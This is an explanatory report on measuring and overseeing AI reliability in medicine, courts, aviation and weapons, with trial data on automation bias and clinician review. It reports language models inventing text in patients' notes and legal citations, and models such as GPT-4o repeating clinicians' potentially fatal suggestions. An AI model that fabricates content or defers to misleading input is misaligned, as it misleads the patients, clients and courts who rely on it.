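Waymo's robotaxis show how much driving is needed to support a strong statistical claim. In November 2026, Fortune reported a Waymo analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to compare over that distance, but deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on US roads. Even if a fleet drove 270 million miles without a particular kind of event, the rule of three would support only an upper limit of about one such event per 90 million miles.

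With less exposure, it can be hard to tell whether a system is improving. Pan and colleagues reanalysed reports from California road tests between late 2017 and late 2019, when Waymo had 224 disengagements, or exits from self-driving mode, in about 2.7 million miles. After allowing for bunching in these events, they could not distinguish Waymo's estimated decline of about 2% a month in the disengagement rate from no change. At its competitor Cruise, the rate fell by about 7% a month, and that decline was still distinguishable from no change after the same adjustment.

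Waymo's cars are a different kind of system from a chatbot, so their safety record is not evidence about language models. Their use and failures are also easier to count. Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, and a crash that injures somebody is hard to overlook. When a language model writes patients' notes, a false sentence may never come to light, and the hospital may not know how many sentences the model wrote. Pan and colleagues make the same complaint about public registries of AI incidents, which describe failures but not how much the systems were used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

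### From test results to a safety case

A failure rate means nothing until someone defines failure and the conditions of use. Pan and colleagues base their engineering programme on those two definitions and the evidence that goes with them. The definition of failure should cover the whole system. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part seems to work, but the repair is wrong. They also count an unsafe action as a failure even when the final answer is correct, and an abstention as a success when the system lacks the evidence to answer.

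The engineers then list each way the system could fail, with its likely cause, warning signs and a control. This method, called failure mode and effects analysis, is long established in industry. To account for severity as well as frequency, Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. That average is hard to estimate from a short test when a few outcomes are catastrophic and many are trivial.

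A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the evidence attached. Pan and colleagues fill in a similar document, a reliability case, for the California road tests. Under much the same headings, a hospital's case for a dosing tool might read:

| Part of the case | Dosing tool |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Give the adult dose of any of 400 listed drugs, or decline |
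| Operating limits | Hospital pharmacists only; no children; no drugs outside the list |
| Failure | A dose outside the approved range, or a missed warning about an interaction |
| Measure | Failures per 10,000 answers, with severe ones counted separately |
| Evidence | 30,000 private questions, each marked by a pharmacist, with no failures; separate results for rare diseases |
| Monitoring | Weekly check of a random sample; a log of every answer that a pharmacist overrides |
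| Retest when | The model, prompt, drug list or search software changes |

Writing the case exposes gaps that an average score would hide. Here, 30,000 answers without a failure support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate for the usual mix of questions. If 300 of those answers concern rare diseases, the upper limit for patients with those diseases is 1 in 100, and the hospital has to decide whether to accept that, test more questions about rare diseases or exclude those diseases from the tool's use.

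The retesting rule takes the most discipline to follow, because a full test after every change may cost too much. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change, retesting the parts it affects, and comparing the failure rate before and after. The IEC's description of the draft third edition of IEC 61508's software part also lists new requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the full edition. With a language model, it is hard to tell which parts a change affects, because a new version can alter the answer to any question. A new model therefore needs nearly the full test, while a correction to one drug's entry may not.

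Littlewood and Strigini's most practical advice is to design the wider system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. In the dosing example, a simple program could compare every dose with a fixed maximum from the hospital's drug database. If the model gives a dangerous overdose once in 1,000 answers and the program stops 99% of them, one gets through in every 100,000 answers. Testers could check both figures separately with a feasible number of trials. They would have to measure the 99% on overdoses that the model produces, because a limit set for the common condition would always allow the familiar 50 mg, even when the patient has the rare condition and 50 mg is an overdose.

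## What human checking catches and what it misses

A fixed dose limit can stop an overdose, but hospitals rely on a person to judge whether a diagnosis fits the patient. If a model gets 1% of answers wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors, 0.1% of answers are still wrong after review.

The result is much worse if the reviewer catches fewer errors or has the same blind spots as the model. Suppose half of the model's errors resemble the familiar 50 mg dose, which looks right to a pharmacist too. The pharmacist catches 90% of the other errors but only 20% of these. A second pharmacist with the same habits then adds little:

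| What each reviewer catches | Still wrong after one reviewer | Still wrong after two |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all errors | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 60% of all errors | 0.40% | 0.16% |
| 90% of half the errors, 20% of the other half | 0.45% | 0.33% |

Reviewers also sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If $e$ is the model's error rate, $c$ the share of errors the reviewer corrects and $f$ the share of correct answers the reviewer spoils, then:

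$$\text{final error rate} = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

If the model is wrong 1% of the time ($e$), and the reviewer corrects 90% of its errors ($c$) but spoils 1% of its correct answers ($f$), the final error rate is 1.09%, slightly worse than with no review at all. The reviewer sees 99 correct answers for every wrong one, and so has far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

Measured catch rates can be far below 90%. The PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, so the catch rate was at most 35%. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician "sent" at least one reply containing an error. At a catch rate of 35%, review would reduce a 1% error rate only to 0.65%.

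### Why reviewers miss errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty with human checking in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators in industrial control rooms. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators also lose skills they don't use, although they need those skills most when the machine fails.

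*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed. It linked complacency, which is checking a machine too little, with automation bias, which is accepting its output without enough checking. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do on a hospital ward. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training does not remove them.

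As models improve and errors become rarer, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. A pharmacist who checks 50 answers a day sees an error about every two days if the model's error rate is 1%, but only about once in 200 working days if it is 0.01%. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 40% because there is so little to find. The share of answers with an uncaught error then falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, so a tenfold improvement in the model reduces the errors that reach patients by only 40%.

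Fluent writing may make errors harder to catch, because a wrong dose in a well-written letter looks just like a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York, junior doctors edited AI-drafted hospital summaries less than physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. This is consistent with the effect, but the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with.

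*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when an answer is hard to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above 25%. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. Correct advice led experts to correct a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

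Skill loss takes longer to appear, and there is less evidence about it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall, and the AI marked images instead of writing text. If the same happens with language models, a hospital's reviewers would gradually lose the skills it depends on to catch errors.

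### What happens when the advice is wrong

In several trials, researchers have knowingly given clinicians wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly selected half of the physicians.

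The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18 points. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Training was not enough protection, though the trial had no untrained group and so can't show whether training helped. Because the comparison group had good advice, part of the 14-point difference comes from losing that help rather than from being misled.

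Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 dermatology questions each. After answering each question, the doctors saw an answer with citations from a retrieval system and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the advice, but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

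Doctors kept their correct answer in 31 (65%) of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and the system was wrong. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These groups are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in its citations. Trusting the citations was still reasonable, because the system was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in a citation, compared with 66% otherwise. Retrieval can therefore make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors harder to reject.

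Experience makes people less likely to accept an AI system's mistakes, but they still accept many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a later simulation in which 20 trainee radiologists saw risk estimates written by a language model. The more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few trainees.

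How the model presents its advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats, a single diagnosis and a list of five possible diagnoses, brought smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

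When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning or a single diagnosis, but 80% of the time if they saw a list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because the model was right more often when it wrote its reasoning out. On cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was not significant. Explanations also do not always counter bad advice. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

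### When the combination helps

These experiments used far more errors than a good model would make. The evidence that clinicians benefit from ordinary advice was weak in 2024 but has since become stronger. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when physicians had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than either group of physicians.

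Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused those cases with a customised model that compared its assessment with the doctor's and criticised both. The 70 US physicians who took part averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the model's opinion before forming their own, and 82% when they saw it afterwards. Training may also make a model's help more useful. In another trial by Qazi and colleagues, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 physicians had taken AI training. Those with access to a model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without.

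*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and harder cases. Ninety-seven participants, mostly kidney specialists, named up to three diagnoses for each case. Those who worked alone included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time. The others answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion, and reached 57.5%.

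The doctors who expected advice gave correct first answers only 25.4% of the time, well below the rate in the group that expected no help. The groups may have differed by chance, but some doctors may also have tried less hard because they knew advice was coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within one of them.

Only 1 of the doctors' 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion from GPT-5. The 69 appear to include answers with which GPT-5 agreed, so this figure doesn't measure how often doctors caught its errors. Doctors more often failed by ignoring good advice. In 178 cases the doctor was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, and the doctor ended up with the right answer in only 85 of them. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

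*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that AI help brought no average gain in a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, because they also gave the AI too little weight. Reviewers have to tell good advice from bad. Telling them to be more sceptical makes them reject more good advice, and telling them to be more trusting makes them accept more bad advice.

These trials can't settle whether a doctor should be involved when a model outscores the doctors who use it. Their cases came with the relevant facts already gathered and one right diagnosis, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find out what to ask and examine. Doctors may also do better in practice than in the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before specialist appointments, and found no sign in the doctors' notes that they had copied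 its assessments.

### Letting the model check the clinician

In the largest tests of language models in live care, the model checked the clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records. GPT-4o reviews each section of the notes in the background when the clinician finishes it. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may ignore. The clinician has to read a red alert before going on, but still makes the decision.

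*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study. The physicians judged care from written notes, so more complete notes could have made it look better than it was.

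The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts rather than lost skill. The share of visits in which their first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, perhaps because they had to write that draft before the tool commented. But nobody tested how they performed after losing access to the tool.

The threshold and timing of alerts took several attempts to get right. If the threshold was too low, clinicians began to ignore alerts. If the alert came when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy, the clinician had usually explained the treatment already and was reluctant to take it back.

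Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better with the tool in a randomised trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

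Expert reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. They examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their choice clinically justified in only 28%. Since most of the advice was sound, much of the benefit was probably lost because clinicians did not fully follow good advice.

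### Who should judge first

A model's answer can shape a human reviewer's judgement before any checking starts, and the same happens when a model reviews a person's answer. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. Yet in a sample of cases where the model was given the physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it was not given them.

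Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Misleading notes from a clinician made models leave out the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs worked best against these suggestions, cutting the average rate at which models repeated them from 32% to 5%.

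In a third arrangement, the doctor and the model each judge the case before seeing the other's answer. Suppose the model is wrong in 1% of cases and the doctor in 10%, independently. Both are wrong in only 0.1% of cases, and disagreement reveals nearly all the other errors. They would disagree in about 108 of every 1,000 cases, with the doctor wrong in 99 of them and the model in 9. Since either may be wrong, neither one's confidence is a good way to settle a disagreement. Somebody has to look at further evidence, such as a test result or a guideline.

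The trials by Chanda and colleagues and by Bentegeac and colleagues came closest to this arrangement, because doctors answered before they saw advice the model had produced without their input. Accuracy rose in both trials, but the doctors in Chanda's trial still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the system contradicted, so committing to an answer first does not stop people from deferring afterwards.

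No trial has compared all three arrangements directly. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between showing the model's opinion first and showing it second, although physicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, so the result does not show which order is safer when the model is wrong. For a common decision with a reliable model, an alert that interrupts only for serious problems takes the least time and has the best evidence from live care. Two independent judgements take more work but make more sense where a single error could be fatal.

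### What a reviewer needs

The arithmetic and the trials point to six requirements for useful oversight, but researchers have tested few of them as remedies:

| Requirement | Why it matters | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A reviewer with 400 answers in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each | Harm from time pressure partly tested; protected review time only recommended |
| Independent source of truth | Rereading a fluent answer can't show that its dose is wrong | Only recommended; other resources were available to the physicians in Pakistan and did not prevent errors |
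| Authority to stop | Catching an error is useless if the reviewer can't act on it | Only recommended; Kenyan clinicians had the final say, but no group lacked it |
| Shown uncertainty | It directs attention to the doubtful answers | Tested in a randomised trial, with a benefit |
| Seeded test errors | They keep errors frequent enough to look for | Used to measure reviewers; only recommended as a remedy |
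| Measured catch rate | Without it, nobody can calculate the final error rate | Measured in experiments; routine measurement only recommended |

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing physicians how uncertain a model's recommendations are. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the cues helped.

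When a warning system selects which answers a person checks, that person doesn't see the errors it misses. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial with 2,164 outpatients in which a chatbot answered questions and a nurse stepped in whenever the software detected doubt. A later check found 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers, six of which the software had not flagged. A hospital that uses such a filter should also have people review a random sample of the unflagged answers.

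Some clinics track the percentage of AI-drafted notes that doctors edit, which a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) recommends as a way to spot a physician who has stopped reading. The percentage is easy to collect, but it doesn't measure how many errors doctors catch, since a doctor can correct a note's grammar and still miss a wrong dose. A hospital could measure the catch rate directly by inserting known errors into the review queue, provided that software removes them before they can reach a patient's record. Airports already test screeners this way by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

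Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes a fairly large sample of seeded errors. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Catching 180 of 200 narrows the range to about 86–94%. The seeded errors should also resemble the model's real ones, including familiar answers that look right and false claims with a genuine citation, because a reviewer who catches every misplaced decimal point may still approve a familiar but wrong dose, such as 50 mg for the patient with the rare disease.

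## Medicine, courts, aviation and weapons: failures, rules and the case for a ban

Some fields leave much more time than others to catch a model's error. A doctor can correct a note before signing it and a lawyer can look up a case before filing a brief, but someone supervising a missile defence system may have only seconds. The rules differ too. Aviation regulators want evidence of safety before anyone uses a system, whereas courts mostly punish errors afterwards.

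### Medicine: invented text in patients' notes

Clinicians use language models to draft replies to patients, summarise records, check treatment plans and write up consultations. To write up a consultation, an AI scribe records the conversation, converts the speech to text, and uses a language model to turn the text into a note for the doctor to correct and approve.

Either step can add things that nobody said. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. Nearly two-fifths of these inventions were harmful, such as those that added violence to an innocent remark.

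Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. The 31 physicians who took part used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit:

| Fault in the draft | Share of drafts | Share with a fault of this kind that risked serious harm if uncorrected |
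|---|---|---|
| Something important left out | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented information | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real remarks wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

At least one fault that risked serious harm appeared in 5.3% of the drafts. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan, and another recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have had such a fault.

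Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied figures, physicians left 15% unedited. They may have read these notes and seen no need for changes, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed.

Error rates look much lower per sentence than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained invented information, and 44% of those inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one sentence with invented information.

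Ontario's government approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy, although its own tests had found faults in all of them. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 recorded the wrong drug in a simulated consultation. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

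These figures are percentages of products, so they do not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also points out that the figures cover tools in use up to summer 2025. But the tests may have made the scribes look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes without the evaluators watching, and could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

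Ontario did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked each note, and the auditor recommended that the software require this confirmation. That would make responsibility clearer, though a doctor could still tick the box without reading the note.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally does not regulate a scribe that only writes notes, because the law does not treat record-keeping software as a medical device. The law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves. Software that interprets a scan needs the FDA's permission. When the agency's advisers met in November 2024 to discuss devices based on generative AI, the FDA had not authorised any. One difficulty is that a manufacturer must state what its device is for and show that it works for that purpose, while a general chatbot will answer almost anything.

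England's health service is stricter about AI scribes. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and clinicians to use only those registered as Class I medical devices. But Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers usually declare their own products compliant.

### Courts: invented cases and real penalties

Lawyers use language models for research and drafting. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The best-known failure is the invented citation. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

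Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models.

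The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal technology vendor, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Since only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered, but his database can include only errors that somebody noticed.

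Most people caught submitting AI-tainted filings to American courts have no lawyer. In *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University counted 160 American cases up to October 2025 in which people represented themselves, against 114 involving lawyers. Of the law firms involved, 90% had 25 or fewer lawyers.

Some of the errors have reached criminal courts and judges. A search of published judgments found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). In one, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement and told it to aim for the highest possible sentence. The Court of Appeal let the four-year sentence stand but condemned the practice. A senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).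 A California appeals court reversed a judgment in a case where, according to Charlotin's database, both a lawyer and the judge had relied on AI.

Invented text in evidence may be harder to catch than an invented case, because the original conversation cannot be looked up in a library. In *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (2026), Hilborne reports concern about the use of these tools by social workers, whose records family courts rely on.

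Courts hold the person who signs a document responsible for it, and one US state now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Courts do not set accuracy standards for lawyers' software. Checking that a cited authority exists is easy, but some lawyers skip it. In an Oregon dispute over a winery, described in NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, and the court found that the lawyers had taken no steps to verify the citations with a standard tool.

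Many offenders receive only a warning, but penalties can be severe:

- A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered the false citations, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.
- A federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer from practising in the district. The lawyer had also destroyed evidence of his AI use, according to Mealey's' *Lawyer Suspended* (2026).
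- Nebraska's Supreme Court struck out a brief and dismissed the appeal, and the lawyer later had his licence temporarily suspended, according to Vaquill AI's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026).

These errors also harm clients when a court dismisses their appeal. A penalty may make other lawyers more careful, but courts impose it only after the harm has occurred.

### Aviation: evidence before use

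Airlines can use language models to answer customers, search documents and do office work. Most of the measured failures come from tests of these tasks. In the Princeton study, for example, even the best agents mishandled nearly one in five simulated airline requests.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for aviation systems whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, such as a camera system that recognises a runway for the pilot. The developer has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and test the finished model on separate data. In late 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this approach.

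The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes systems whose parameters are fixed before use from those that keep learning in service. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) deals with the fixed kind first and recommends starting with lower-risk uses.

A language model with fixed parameters is a learned system in this sense, so training alone does not exclude it, but the required evidence is an obstacle. Conventional standards for aviation software require engineers to trace code to written requirements, and nobody can trace a model's sentence about fuel to particular parameters in that way. EASA's alternative depends on defined operating conditions, but a chatbot accepts any text. Failures of the most critical functions must also be rarer than any feasible test could demonstrate.

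A much narrower tool might qualify, such as one that converts a controller's spoken instruction into one of a fixed list of commands, which the pilot then confirms. Engineers could test every command in many accents, and a simple program could reject an altitude outside the permitted range.

### Weapons: human judgement and the Pentagon dispute

Armed forces use language models for office work, intelligence analysis and planning. In 2023, the software company Palantir demonstrated a chatbot-style system that suggested ways to attack an enemy tank. OpenAI and the arms maker Anduril announced a partnership in 2024 to detect and respond to threats from the air. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote in his newsletter that generative AI appears to have been used in the US raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Its role in the raid is unclear.

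M. L. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, writes in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that there is no public data on how generative AI performs in weapons. Failure rates from hospitals and courts are no substitute, because the tasks are so different.

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. The directive also requires realistic testing, and retesting after changes. Most weapons that select and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before use. A chatbot that suggests targets to an officer is not such a weapon, so these approvals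 may not apply to it even if the officer accepts every suggestion.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under separate laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld another by two votes to one.

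The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The ruling concerns who controls a model and does not settle whether any model is accurate enough for a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, complains that the argument over companies' "red lines" has drawn attention away from that question.

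### The EU's duties on accuracy and oversight

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and the instructions must state how accurate the system is. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

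Neither article sets a number for accuracy. Article 14 also says overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when they received wrong advice.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date covers tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not ordinary tools for lawyers. The Act as adopted in 2024 put many medical devices in the later group. It applies to aircraft mainly through EASA's own rules and excludes systems used only for military purposes.

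### The argument for prohibition

Cummings wants governments to ban any use of generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern a weapon. She applies the same argument to every safety-critical system, which she defines as one that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death. The ban would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have realistic places to test their systems.

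Cummings's case applies even to models that are usually right. Suppose a drone inspects 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks, and labels 99% of each kind correctly. It will identify 99 of the tanks but also label 99 other vehicles as tanks, so half of the vehicles it labels as tanks will be something else. An operator could manage this if doubtful labels came with a warning, but Cummings argues that AI vision systems often give wrong labels with high confidence, and that no method reliably predicts when a generative model will hallucinate.

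Military decisions also require more than recognising objects. Cummings distinguishes skills such as keeping a drone level, rules such as staying inside an area, knowledge for situations that no rule covers, and expertise for the most uncertain ones. In 1991, US forces bombed an Iraqi plant with an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. The Americans said the plant made biological weapons, and people still argue about whether it was a legitimate target. A decision like that depends on a site's history and the chance of deception, and an invented fact about either could change the decision.

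She expects human supervision to fail when it is most needed. False information can overwhelm an operator who has little time, making them more likely to accept whatever the machine recommends. Self-driving cars have human helpers, but a weapon may act too fast for a person to help.

Finally, she compares generative AI with military drones, which went through 30 years of research before their first deployment in 1995. That gave engineers time to find out how the drones failed. Generative AI reached the market in about six years, with no military research and development behind it.

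### Which of her points survive newer results

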